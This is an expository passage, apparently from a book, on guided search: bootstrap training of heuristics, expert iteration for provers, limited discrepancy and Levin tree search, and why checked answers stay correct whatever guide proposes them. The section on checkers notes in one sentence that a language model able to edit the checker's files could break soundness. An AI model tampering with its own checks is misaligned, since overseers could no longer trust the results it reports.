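DeepCoder's training data came from programs that a computer could generate at will. Other fields often have plenty of problems but few known solutions. In those fields, the search can produce its own training data. It first solves some of the problems with a weak guide. A better guide is then trained on the checked solutions, and the search uses it to solve more problems.

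Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte (2010), in *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions*, turned this idea into a working procedure, now called the Bootstrap process. Marco Ernandes and Marco Gori had proposed it in 2004 but never implemented it. It starts with a weak heuristic and a set of unsolved problems, and repeats these steps:

1. Search for a solution to each problem with the current heuristic, for at most one second at first.
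2. For each solved problem, record every state on the solution path and its distance from the goal.
3. If the search has solved more than 75 new problems, train a new heuristic on the records and remove the solved problems from the set. Otherwise, double the time limit.

The process ends when fewer than 75 problems remain or the time limit exceeds 512 seconds. Recording every state on the path gives the heuristic many labels from one solution, covering both short and long distances.

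Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues tried this on the Fifteen Puzzle, training on 500 random starting positions. With the initial heuristic, IDA* generated an average of 132.7 million nodes per test problem. The average fell to 422,554 after the first round of training, 76,928 after the second, and 32,425 after the third, about 4,000 times lower than at the start. Training took 11 minutes in all.

The solutions also became longer, from optimal at the start to 4.5 percent above optimal at the end. A learned heuristic can overestimate, which leads IDA* to longer solutions, whose lengths then become labels for the next heuristic. The solution check doesn't prevent this, because it accepts any sequence of moves that reaches the goal.

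If the first heuristic solves too few problems to learn from, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues generate easier ones by making random moves backwards from the goal. They use longer sequences of moves as the heuristic improves. The learning process also seems to need problems of intermediate difficulty, so that each heuristic can solve some that the previous one couldn't, though they have no proof of this.

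The version for policies is usually called *expert iteration*, a name from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which applied it to the board game Hex. A tree search acts as the expert, and a neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate its moves. The network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

In formal proof, unlike in a game, a checker can ensure that only valid solutions enter the training data. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), a language model writes 16 candidate proofs for each statement, Lean checks them, and one randomly chosen valid proof goes into the training set. AlphaProof also learned from its own checked proofs. Checking can take a lot of computation. For Goedel-Prover, it took 10 hours on 8,000 processors, while one pass through the training data took about 12 hours on four graphics processors.

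Failed steps can also help train the model. Xin and colleagues pair a step from a finished proof with one the model tried at the same point that caused an error in Lean. They train the model to prefer the step from the proof. This doesn't help with steps that Lean accepts but that lead nowhere, which can waste far more search time.

### Why easy problems become over-represented

A model that trains only on its own solutions gets most of its data from problems it can already solve. Suppose it solves an easy problem in 90 percent of attempts and a hard one in 2 percent, and tries each problem eight times. On average, it will produce 7.2 correct solutions to the easy problem and 0.16 to the hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, about 98 percent of the solutions in the training set will be to easy ones.

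Keeping only one solution for each problem, as Goedel-Prover does, reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. The model will almost certainly solve the easy problem at least once in eight tries. For the hard problem, the chance is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15 percent. Easy problems then make up about 87 percent of the training set.

Correct long solutions are especially rare. If each step is right with probability 0.9, a 5-step solution succeeds 59 percent of the time and a 30-step solution only 4 percent. Training on the correct solutions can worsen the imbalance, because the model gets better at the easy problems and generates even more solutions to them in the next round.

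Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied language models that trained on their own solutions to mathematics problems. The test for correctness compared only a solution's final answer with the known one. The data the models generated had a smaller share of hard problems and shorter solutions than the original data. With several tries at each problem, the models improved most in the first round of training and stopped improving after the third. With only one or two tries, three of the models did worse than after training on the original solutions.

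Ding and colleagues then supplied a reference solution for every problem that a model had failed to solve, and the results improved. That suggests the missing hard problems were part of the cause, although the reference solutions also contained information that the models had not produced themselves. Progress can also slow simply because the remaining problems are harder. *OptProver* (2026) gives this explanation for a theorem prover that gained most in its first round of expert iteration and less in each later one.

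One remedy is to leave out the easy problems. In each round, Xin and colleagues first run a search that uses only the steps to which the model assigns the highest probability. They remove any theorem this search proves and discard the proof, so only the remaining theorems can add to the training data. The average length of the proofs the system found rose from 10.2 steps in a sample from an earlier round to 16.7 in a sample from a later one. The Bootstrap process similarly removes solved problems and trains each new heuristic on newly solved ones.

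Another remedy is to create problems of the right difficulty. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes STP, in which one part of the training loop generates statements that the current prover can barely prove.

Harder problems don't always make better training data. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports experiments with small language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems at five levels of difficulty. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on level-four problems after training on only the first three levels than after training on all five. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because a random sample of the same size from all five levels gave even worse results than the full set. The most useful problems for a given model seem to be those it can solve occasionally, and these change as it improves.

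### Branch prediction in processors

Computer processors also predict which branch to take. A conditional branch is an instruction that makes a program continue in one of two places, depending on a test such as "is n greater than 40?" A modern processor starts work on many instructions before earlier ones have finished, so it often reaches a branch before the result of the test is available. It then predicts the result and works ahead. It keeps this work if the prediction was right, and otherwise discards it and goes back to take the other branch. A wrong prediction slows the program but doesn't change its results.

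That cost is easy to estimate. Suppose that one instruction in five is a branch and that a wrong prediction wastes 15 cycles, where a cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. With 95 percent accuracy, the average cost per instruction is

0.2 × 0.05 × 15 = 0.15 extra cycles

With 99 percent accuracy, wrong predictions add an average of 0.2 × 0.01 × 15 = 0.03 cycles per instruction. If the processor could otherwise finish four instructions per cycle, or one every 0.25 cycles, wrong predictions would increase the running time by 60 percent at 95 percent accuracy and by 12 percent at 99 percent. The improvement of four percentage points matters a great deal because it removes four-fifths of the errors.

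*Taming Wild Branches* (Behrendt, Pun and Nair, 2025) gives the usual penalty for a wrong prediction as 15 to 30 cycles. The paper's predictor averages 3.40 errors per 1,000 instructions, which add between 0.05 and 0.10 cycles per instruction. If one instruction in five is a branch, the predictor is 98.3 percent accurate. *RUNLTS* (2025) describes another predictor from that year's branch prediction championship and reports 3.20 errors per 1,000 instructions.

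Both use a design called TAGE. It keeps several tables of past results, each covering a different length of recent branch history, and bases its prediction on the longest history that matches the current one. According to *Dissecting Conditional Branch Predictors of Apple Firestorm and Qualcomm Oryon* (2024), commercial processors from AMD, Arm and Intel also use TAGE. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, every entry in the 2026 championship used some form of these tables, including the first entry developed by AI agents.

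A few branches cause many of the remaining errors. Behrendt and colleagues cite a trace of 30 million instructions in which fewer than ten branches caused over half the errors. They added small neural predictors for such branches, which reduced the average error rate by only 1.4 percent. Simply enlarging the original tables gave about half that improvement.

In *The Non-Predictability of Mispredicted Branches using Timing Information*, Constantinou, Perais and Sazeides (2026) examine one difficult branch in detail. It belongs to a sorting routine that repeatedly splits a list into smaller parts, and it tests whether a part has more than 40 items. The answer is usually no. By the time the routine returns to a large part, it has typically handled at least seven small ones, so the predictor has just learned to predict "no" and is wrong. The common case dominates what the predictor learns, much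 as easy problems dominate a prover's training data.

A processor has a large advantage over a search because it soon resolves each branch and can check its prediction. By the 14th cycle, it had resolved about 98 percent of the occurrences of that sorting branch. Each result limits wasted work and gives the predictor a new label, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The processor discards the results of work on the wrong branch, though that work can leave measurable traces, such as data loaded into fast memory.

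A wrong choice in a search may produce no error. When the checker rejects a finished candidate, it rules out only that candidate, and the next one in the same branch might still be an answer. Depth-first search therefore has to finish the whole subtree before it goes back, unless some rule shows earlier that the branch contains no answer, as when two 7s appear in the same row of a Sudoku. A processor loses about the same amount of time wherever it mispredicts a branch, whereas the time depth-first search loses depends on the size of the subtree.

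## How the guide's accuracy sets the amount of search

How much work a guide saves depends on how often it is right and on how the search recovers when it is wrong. For example, suppose a binary tree of depth 20 has a single answer among the 1,048,576 nodes on its last level. At every node, the guide gives one child a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Along the path to the answer, the child with 0.9 is the right one 90 percent of the time, independently at each step.

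The simplest way to use this guide is to take its preferred child 20 times and give up if that fails. This works only if all 20 predictions are right, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or 12 percent. With 99 percent accuracy it would work 82 percent of the time.

### What depth-first search loses

In ordered depth-first search, a wrong choice at the root makes the search explore everything below that choice before trying the other branch. This adds 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 nodes, or half the tree. A wrong choice at the second step adds 524,287 nodes, and one at the last step adds a single node.

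The search visits about 210,000 nodes on average, and the first step accounts for half of them. Trying children in random order would take about 1,049,000 visits on average, so a guide that is right nine times out of ten eliminates only four-fifths of the visits.

Real guides may do worse than this, because the early choices are often the hardest to predict. *Limited discrepancy search revisited* (Prosser and Unsworth, 2011) describes a common belief that heuristics are less reliable near the top of the tree, before the search has made many decisions.

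### Limiting the number of wrong predictions

DeepCoder's sort and add method softens early mistakes by restricting which functions the search may use. Another approach is to restrict how often the search may depart from the guide. Harvey and Ginsberg (1995), in *Limited Discrepancy Search*, reasoned that a good guide usually fails because of only one or two wrong turns. They call each departure from the guide's first choice a *discrepancy*. Their algorithm tries the path with no discrepancies, then all paths with at most one, then all paths with at most two, and so on. On a binary tree, one round looks like this:

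```
probe(node, k):
    if node is an answer: return node
    if node has no children: return "none"
    if k > 0:
        result = probe(second choice, k - 1)
        if result is not "none": return result
    return probe(first choice, k)
```

The search calls `probe(root, 0)`, `probe(root, 1)`, `probe(root, 2)` and so on. In each round after the first, it tries departures near the root before those lower down, whereas depth-first search tries the lowest ones first.

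In the depth-20 tree, there is one path with no discrepancies, 20 with one, and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 with two. These 211 paths cover every case with at most two wrong predictions, or about 68 percent of cases. The search visits at most 1,813 nodes to try them all, including the repeated rounds. Depth-first search limited to the same number of nodes would succeed in at most 35 percent of cases, because one wrong choice in the first ten steps adds at least 2,047 nodes to the search.

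Korf's version in *Improved limited discrepancy search* (1996) removes the repetition by generating each path only once. On a full search of the depth-20 tree, the original generates 11 times as many paths as Korf's. The difference is small if the search stops early, since after the two-discrepancy round the original has generated 233 paths instead of 211.

Harvey and Ginsberg calculated how many paths a search must try to have an even chance of success in a tree of height 100, where about one path in 38,000 leads to an answer. Choosing paths at random takes 26,096 tries. Limited discrepancy search takes about 20 if the guide picks the right child seven times out of eight when only one child can lead to an answer.

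Limited discrepancy search did far better than ordinary backtracking on 13 job-shop scheduling problems, in which a program decides the order in which jobs use shared machines. With 500,000 nodes per problem, its schedules averaged 4.9 percent longer than the best known. But depth-first search with restarts did equally well, and a method that allows only short backtracks reached 4.2 percent. Combining short backtracks with limited discrepancy search gave the best result, 3.7 percent. The combination doesn't count a wrong turn that soon leads to a dead end as a discrepancy.

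### Levin tree search

Limited discrepancy search counts every departure from the guide's preferred child equally, even though taking the second child is a much smaller departure when the guide gives the two children probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 than when it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. A policy's path probabilities capture this difference, and a search could use them by expanding the most probable open node first.

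In an infinite tree, a search that always expands the most probable node may never find an answer that exists. Orseau and colleagues prove this with a root whose two children each have probability 1/2. The left child leads to an endless chain of nodes with one child each, so the path probability stays at 1/2. From the right child down, every node has two equally likely children, so the path probability falls to 1/4 at depth two. The frontier always contains a chain node with probability 1/2, so the search never expands a node with probability 1/4.

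Their remedy, Levin tree search, takes account of depth as well. It expands the open node with the lowest value of

(depth + 1) / path probability

The name refers to Leonid Levin, whose 1973 method for searching through programs weighs a program's probability against its running time. On the endless chain, the values are 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and so on. A node at depth two on the other side has value 3 / (1/4) = 12, so the search reaches it after at most five chain nodes.

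This priority also guarantees that the search expands at most (d + 1)/p nodes, including the answer itself, where d is the answer's depth and p is its path probability. If there are several answers, the limit is the lowest value of (d + 1)/p among them.

To prove this, let c be the answer's value. Values never fall along a path, because depth increases and probability never does. The search therefore expands nodes in order of value, and every node it expands up to the answer has a value of at most c. These nodes form a tree, and for each leaf of that tree, depth + 1 is at most c times the leaf's probability.

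Every expanded node lies on the path to some tip, and that path contains depth + 1 nodes, counting the tip itself. The number of expanded nodes is therefore at most the sum of depth + 1 over all the tips, which is at most c times the sum of the tips' probabilities. Since no tip lies below another, those probabilities add up to at most 1, so the search expands at most c nodes.

For the depth-20 tree, the bound is 21/0.9^20, or about 173, when every prediction is right. Each wrong prediction replaces a factor of 0.9 with 0.1, which multiplies the bound by nine. The last column of the table gives the most expansions the search can actually need, found by counting the nodes whose value is no higher than the answer's.

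| Wrong predictions | Share of cases | Levin bound | Most expansions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 173 | 49 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 1,555 | 287 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 13,991 | 1,631 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 125,921 | 7,602 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 1.13 million | 27,923 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 10.2 million | 82,167 |

The bound is loose because the proof counts an ancestor once for every tip below it. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) reduces this repeated counting by using a different priority, the sum of 1/probability over the nodes on the path. When there are no wrong predictions, this lowers the bound from 173 to 73.

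Because this guide always gives 0.9 and 0.1, Levin tree search searches the tree in nearly the same order as limited discrepancy search. The two differ more when the guide's confidence varies from node to node. The policy can also be a language model, as in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026), but the bound then covers only answers that the sampled steps can reach.

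### Rare cases dominate the average

The median case in the example has two wrong predictions and needs at most 1,631 expansions. The average is much higher, up to about 10,000, because the 13 percent of cases with four or more wrong predictions account for about 80 percent of the work.

Averaging the bounds gives an even more lopsided result. The guide's probabilities are exactly right here, so the answer is at a given leaf with probability p, the leaf's path probability. The bound for that leaf is 21/p, so each leaf adds p × 21/p = 21 to the average, however small its p. With 1,048,576 leaves, the average bound is about 22 million, more than ten times the number of nodes in the tree.

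A more accurate guide makes fewer mistakes, but each one can lead to more search. If the guide assigns its preferred child a probability of 0.99 and is right 99 percent of the time, the bound falls to 26 when every prediction is right, which happens in 82 percent of cases. With one wrong prediction, the bound is about 2,540, compared with 1,555 for the less confident guide.

Training can take the amount of search into account. Orseau and Lelis weight each solved problem by the number of expansions it took, so a problem that needed 100,000 has 1,000 times the weight of one that needed 100. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) trains the policy to minimize the sum of the bounds. With either method, the hard problems that the search solves influence training more than they would if every solution counted equally, but problems it never solves still contribute nothing.

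### Protecting against overconfidence

So far, the right child has never had a probability below 0.1. Suppose instead that it once gets 0.001 and gets 0.9 at the other 19 steps. The Levin bound is then

21 / (0.9^19 × 0.001) ≈ 155,000

Mixing in a little uniform probability reduces the damage. With a 1 percent mixture, each child gets 99 percent of the guide's probability plus 1 percent of 0.5. This raises 0.001 to 0.00599 and lowers 0.9 to 0.896, so the bound becomes

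21 / (0.896^19 × 0.00599) ≈ 28,000

When the guide makes no mistakes, the mixture raises the bound only from 173 to 189. If the guide gives the right child a probability of zero, the answer's value is infinite without the mixture, and the search is not guaranteed to find it. The mixture gives a bound of about 34,000 in that case.

The small increase in the bound at each step compounds on long paths. In the worst case, a 1 percent uniform share multiplies the bound by 1/0.99^1000, or about 23,000, over 1,000 steps. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the uniform share as the path gets longer. One such schedule limits the factor to about 1,000 over the same number of steps.

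Another method mixes policies over whole paths instead of single steps. If two policies each get half the weight, every path has at least half the probability that either policy gives it. The bound on search is therefore at most twice that of the better policy, even if nobody knows in advance which one is better. This helps when one guide fails completely on some problems. It helps much less when a good guide is mixed with a uniform policy and makes one terrible prediction, because the uniform policy would then have to find the entire path.

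### The Sokoban experiment

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Orseau and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. Their policy was a neural network they had trained by reinforcement learning. They compared their methods with LAMA, a general-purpose planner that relies on a hand-designed heuristic and needs no training.

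| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled path per level | 669 | 94,000 |
| Up to 200 sampled paths per level | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| Levin tree search with 1% uniform probability | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.15 million |

Levin tree search solved only 88 levels with a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, so the network was providing useful guidance. Search also made up for much of what the network had not learned. During training, the network solved only about 65 percent of levels when it followed a single path, and it never learned from solutions to the harder ones.

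LAMA needed fewer than half as many expansions in total as Levin tree search, but two of the 1,000 levels account for that result. Levin tree search used about 3.9 million expansions on those two. On the other 998, it used about 2.7 million and LAMA used about 3.1 million. Levin tree search solved the easiest 95 percent of levels with an average of about 168 expansions each.

Adding 1 percent uniform probability slightly slowed the search on easier levels and sped it up on the hardest ones, much as in the calculation above. Overall, it reduced the number of expansions by about 1.6 million.

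### When repeated sampling does better

A program can follow random paths instead of searching systematically. It chooses each step with the probability the policy gives it and, if the path fails, starts again from the root. It needs very little memory because it stores only the current path, but it may try the same failed path many times.

With a single answer at depth 20, a random path succeeds with probability p and visits 21 nodes. Sampling therefore needs 21/p expansions on average, which equals the Levin bound. Levin tree search never needs more and often needs far fewer. With two wrong predictions in the example, sampling averages 13,991 expansions, while Levin tree search needs at most 1,631.

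Sampling can need far fewer expansions than Levin tree search when many paths lead to answers. Suppose that half the leaves in the depth-20 tree are answers and the guide gives every child 0.5. Levin tree search expands all 1,048,575 nodes above the last level before it tests any leaf. A random path has a 50 percent chance of success, so sampling needs about two paths, or 42 expansions. The number of expansions sampling needs depends on the total probability of all the answers, while the Levin bound depends on the single answer with the lowest value.

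This kind of sampling needs a length limit. If every answer lies below the limit, no number of attempts will find one. If the limit is much too high, failed paths take longer than necessary. LubyTS, also from Orseau and colleagues, avoids having to choose one limit by varying it in a fixed pattern:

1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8, …

Each length is the largest power of 2 that divides the attempt's number, so the 12th attempt has length 4 and the 16th has length 16. The pattern adapts a method by Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman for restarting randomized programs. Short attempts are frequent, but arbitrarily long ones eventually occur. If the answers within depth limit D have a total probability q, the expected number of expansions is at most

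D + (D/q) × (log₂(D/q) + 6.1)

This holds for whichever D gives the lowest result, and the program doesn't need to know that D. In the depth-20 example with no wrong predictions, counting the root makes D 21, and the bound is about 2,360. That is about 14 times as much search as sampling with the right limit.

Half the attempts in this pattern have length 1, which is too short to be useful in Sokoban, where many solutions take around 30 moves. Multiplying every length by 32 raised the number of levels LubyTS solved in 256 attempts from 753 to 870.

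Enumeration also helps when paths lead back to the same states. If the policy depends only on the current state, Levin tree search can skip a repeated state as long as the earlier path to it was at least as probable. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a binary tree in which every left child returns to the starting state. By skipping repeats, the search expands only about 2d nodes down to depth d. Random sampling keeps no record of visited states, so it still needs exponentially many expansions to reach a single answer at that depth.

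### Adding a heuristic to the policy

Levin tree search ranks a node by the work needed to reach that node. A better measure would be the work needed to reach an answer below it. Policy-guided Heuristic Search, or PHS, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to approximate this. Let g be the number of nodes on the path so far, including the root, and let h be the estimated number of steps left. One version, PHS_h, expands the node with the lowest value of

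(g + h) / path probability

This accounts for the length of the remaining path but ignores how its steps will reduce the probability. Another version, PHS*, assumes that the remaining steps will be about as probable as those so far. If ten steps have a combined probability of 0.35 and the heuristic predicts ten more, the full path should have a probability of roughly 0.35², or 0.12. The formula is

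(g + h) / (path probability)^(1 + h/g)

If the heuristic h never overestimates, the guarantee for PHS_h is at least as good as the one for Levin tree search. This is not assured for PHS*, because its estimate of future probabilities may be wrong. Learned heuristics can overestimate, so in practice the guarantee for PHS_h may also be worse than the one for Levin tree search.

Orseau and Lelis also prove that no method can improve much on the policy-only bound in every tree. Their proof uses a tree that splits once, at the root, into separate chains. The policy assigns the chains probabilities that add up to 1. After any search method has run for a while, the proof divides the number of nodes expanded on each chain by that chain's probability. It then takes the chain with the lowest ratio, r, and places the answer two nodes beyond the last one expanded there.

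Each chain has received at least r times its probability in expansions, so the method has made at least r expansions in total. If the root's expansion isn't counted, this gives a lower bound of 18/p for an answer at depth 20, while the upper bound for Levin tree search is 20/p. The lower bound applies to trees built to be hard for a particular method. Other trees can be much easier to search, and a heuristic can contain information about them that the policy lacks.

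Orseau and Lelis included both versions of PHS in the three-puzzle comparison described earlier. The table gives each method's average expansions on the problems it solved, which is all 1,000 unless noted.

| Method | Sokoban | *The Witness* | Five-by-five sliding tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search | 2,640 | 520 | 39,006 (9 solved) |
| PHS_h | 2,130 | 408 | 58,692 (4 solved) |
| PHS* | 1,522 | 782 | 2,867 |
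| Weighted A* | 3,729 | 18,345 (999 solved) | 1,990 |

PHS* is the variant that solved every problem, but it was fastest only in Sokoban. On sliding tiles, PHS_h gave the heuristic too little influence. Weighted A* was faster than PHS* there and found shorter solutions, averaging 130 moves compared with 224. PUCT, the search rule in AlphaZero, uses both a policy and a value estimate, but solved only 229 Sokoban levels and no sliding-tile problems. It was designed for games with opponents and returns to the root for each expansion, which wastes time in these puzzles.

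### Starting again from promising nodes

In all the policy-based searches above, a node's priority includes the probability of the entire path from the root, so the difficulties of successive parts of a problem multiply. Suppose the depth-20 tree has no useful guide, so every child gets probability 0.5, but there is a recognizable sign of progress, such as a useful lemma in a proof search, at depth 10 on the path to the answer. Finding the sign takes at most 2,047 visits, and searching below it takes at most about as many again. A search that ignores the sign may have to visit all 2,097,151 nodes.

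A search can't commit to the first sign it finds, because some signs are misleading. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis's algorithm, √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), in effect starts a Levin tree search at every node it visits and divides the work among these searches. A function called a *rerooter* gives each node a weight that determines its search's share of the work. To rank a node, the algorithm treats each of its ancestors in turn as the root, calculates the node's cost from there, and divides that cost by the ancestor's weight. It uses the lowest result.

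If there is one true sign at depth 10, and the sign and the root have equal weights, √LTS needs at most 2 × 2,047 = 4,094 visits. Adding nine misleading signs at the same depth raises the bound to 11 × 2,047 = 22,517. If all 1,024 nodes at depth 10 have signs, the bound is about 2.1 million and the advantage disappears.

When a path is divided into stretches, the amount of search generally depends on the difficulty of the hardest stretch, multiplied by a factor for the work spent elsewhere, rather than on the product of all their difficulties. If Levin tree search takes time T, √LTS with q well-placed restarting points takes time proportional to q × T^(1/q) in the best case.

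If all the weights are equal, infinitely many misleading signs could keep √LTS from ever reaching the answer. Dividing each new weight by the total so far prevents this. The bound on the amount of search is then worse than Levin tree search's by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the total weight.

The 2024 paper includes one worked example, a Sokoban level designed to show the effect. The policy is almost uniform, and the rerooter gives weight to nodes where a box has just reached a marked square. The weights fall as such nodes become more common. √LTS solved the level in 1,853 visits, while the bound for Levin tree search was 195,879,469. This comparison exaggerates the speedup because the larger number is an upper limit, not the result of a run.

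In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-written rules with three automatic rerooters. The first groups closely connected states into clusters and gives more weight to nodes in small clusters, so more search goes to newly entered regions. The second gives more weight to nodes that a learned heuristic estimates are closer to the goal. The third adds the two weights.

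Each system started from a randomly initialized network and trained on its own solutions. One system, from *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025), uses a network to generate intermediate goals. The player collects diamonds and keys in BoulderDash, turns raw materials into tools in CraftWorld, and makes a round trip through several cities on a grid in the travelling salesman puzzle. The figures are the number of expansions each system used in training, in millions.

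| Domain | Levin tree search | Subgoal method | Clusters | Heuristic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | 1,463 (unfinished) | 94 | 129 | 24 | 28 |
| CraftWorld | 804 (unfinished) | 252 | 479 (unfinished) | 165 | 156 |
| Sokoban | 173 | 127 | 171 | 100 | 95 |
| Travelling salesman | 1,654 | 23 | 68 | 694 | 13 |

The combined rerooter used the fewest expansions in three domains and came close to the best in BoulderDash. The heuristic alone did badly on the travelling salesman puzzle, where returning to a city too early makes the problem unsolvable even when the resulting state looks close to the goal.

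After training, the gains on new problems varied more. In the travelling salesman puzzle, the combined rerooter needed an average of 56 expansions, compared with 217 for Levin tree search and 46 for the subgoal method. In Sokoban, it needed 1,736, slightly fewer than Levin tree search's 1,914 but more than Weighted A*'s 1,201. The versions that used only clusters or only the heuristic needed more expansions there than Levin tree search, about 2,600 each.

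Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban's states don't divide neatly into clusters. They counted an average of 16.6 connections across each cluster's boundary, compared with 7.6 in the simplest version of BoulderDash. Because Sokoban's clusters have so many connections between them, entering a new one is a weaker sign of progress.

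## Why a checked answer does not depend on the guide

Poor predictions can multiply the amount of search by thousands, but they can't make the system return a wrong answer, as long as two conditions hold:

1. If the checker accepts an answer, that answer meets the specification.
2. The system returns an answer only if the checker has accepted it.

The system returns only answers that the checker accepts, and the checker accepts only answers that meet the specification. Every answer the system returns therefore meets the specification. Neither condition depends on the guide, so this holds for any guide, even a random number generator or a program designed to cause as much trouble as possible.

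The number of failed attempts doesn't matter either, because a sound checker accepts only correct answers. An answer that passes after a million rejections is as correct as one that passes on the first try. By contrast, a scientist who tests a million hypotheses will find some that look right by chance.

A hostile guide can still do damage by putting correct answers last or never proposing them. It can also influence which correct answer the search returns. In the list puzzle, it could favour a program that fits the one example but fails on other lists. The argument also assumes that the guide affects the result only through the candidates it proposes. A language model that can edit the checker's files could break the first condition.

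These two conditions do not guarantee completeness or speed. A system whose checker rejects every candidate satisfies both conditions but never returns an answer. Completeness requires the search to reach an answer and the checker to accept it, and speed depends on the guide and the search order.

### The gap between finding and checking

The argument holds no matter how long each check takes, but a system with very slow checks would be unusable. Guided search is practical when checking an answer takes much less time than finding one unaided.

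The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a university with 400 students and housing for 100, whose dean has a list of pairs of students who must not both get a place. A program can check a proposed group of 100 by looking up each of its 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs in the list, but there are about 2 × 10^96 possible groups.

Satisfiability has the same structure. The problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. For example:

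(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Setting a and c to true and b to false works, and a reader can confirm this by looking at each bracket. With 100 variables and 400 brackets of three terms each, checking an answer means looking at no more than 1,200 terms. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to set the variables, most of which good solvers avoid trying.

Like Sudoku, both problems belong to NP when stated as yes-or-no questions. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, whether or not one can be found quickly.

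The P versus NP question, which Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin formulated independently in 1971, is whether finding an answer is ever fundamentally harder than checking it for problems in this class. It remains open, although the evidence shifted in 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. He raised it to 96 percent in November, when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. For now, finding is known to be harder than checking only with the methods we have. The reliability argument would still hold if P = NP, because it doesn't assume that answers are hard to find.

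### RSA-896

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Cryptographers gauge that difficulty with challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes. *New RSA number factored* (John D. Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's model Claude on 19 September, the second record in 16 days.

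*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two factors in full. Each factor has 135 digits, so multiplying them by hand takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products. At one per second, a person could do these in about five hours and then add them up. A laptop does the whole calculation in a fraction of a second. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means that roughly 1,100 graphics processors were running on average.

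As numbers get larger, the work of factoring them grows much faster than the work of checking the factors. By Cook's estimate, breaking a 2,048-bit key, the minimum recommended size, would take about 10 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Checking the key's factors by long multiplication would take less than six times as much work as checking those of RSA-260.

Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, not to guide a tree search. A mistake in that code could have wasted the ten days, but it couldn't have made two wrong numbers multiply to RSA-896. Multiplying the numbers shows only whether they are factors, but another fast test can check whether they are prime.

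### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n numbers into another. At each point, the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small volumes, and if it isn't zero, the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

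Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, refuted it on 19 July 2026 with a map in three dimensions that he had found using the AI model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his announcement on social media. The map sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

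f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A counterexample needs a constant non-zero determinant and two points with the same image, since a map that sends two points to one place has no inverse. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term except z contains x or y. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2, which gives

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

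So the two points have the same image. The determinant takes more algebra, but everything cancels except −2. A short Mathematica program, such as the one in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*, can do the whole check.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this "an extremely quick verification" and explains why brute force would probably not have found the map. The map's three polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, with 1,329 non-constant coefficients that all had to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

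Tao also wrote that in this form the construction looks like "a massive miracle". A geometric explanation came later. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits David Speyer with showing that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Mathematicians could be sure that the conjecture was false before they understood why this map worked. The two-dimensional case is still open, but the example settles every higher dimension because, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains, one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

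### Certificates

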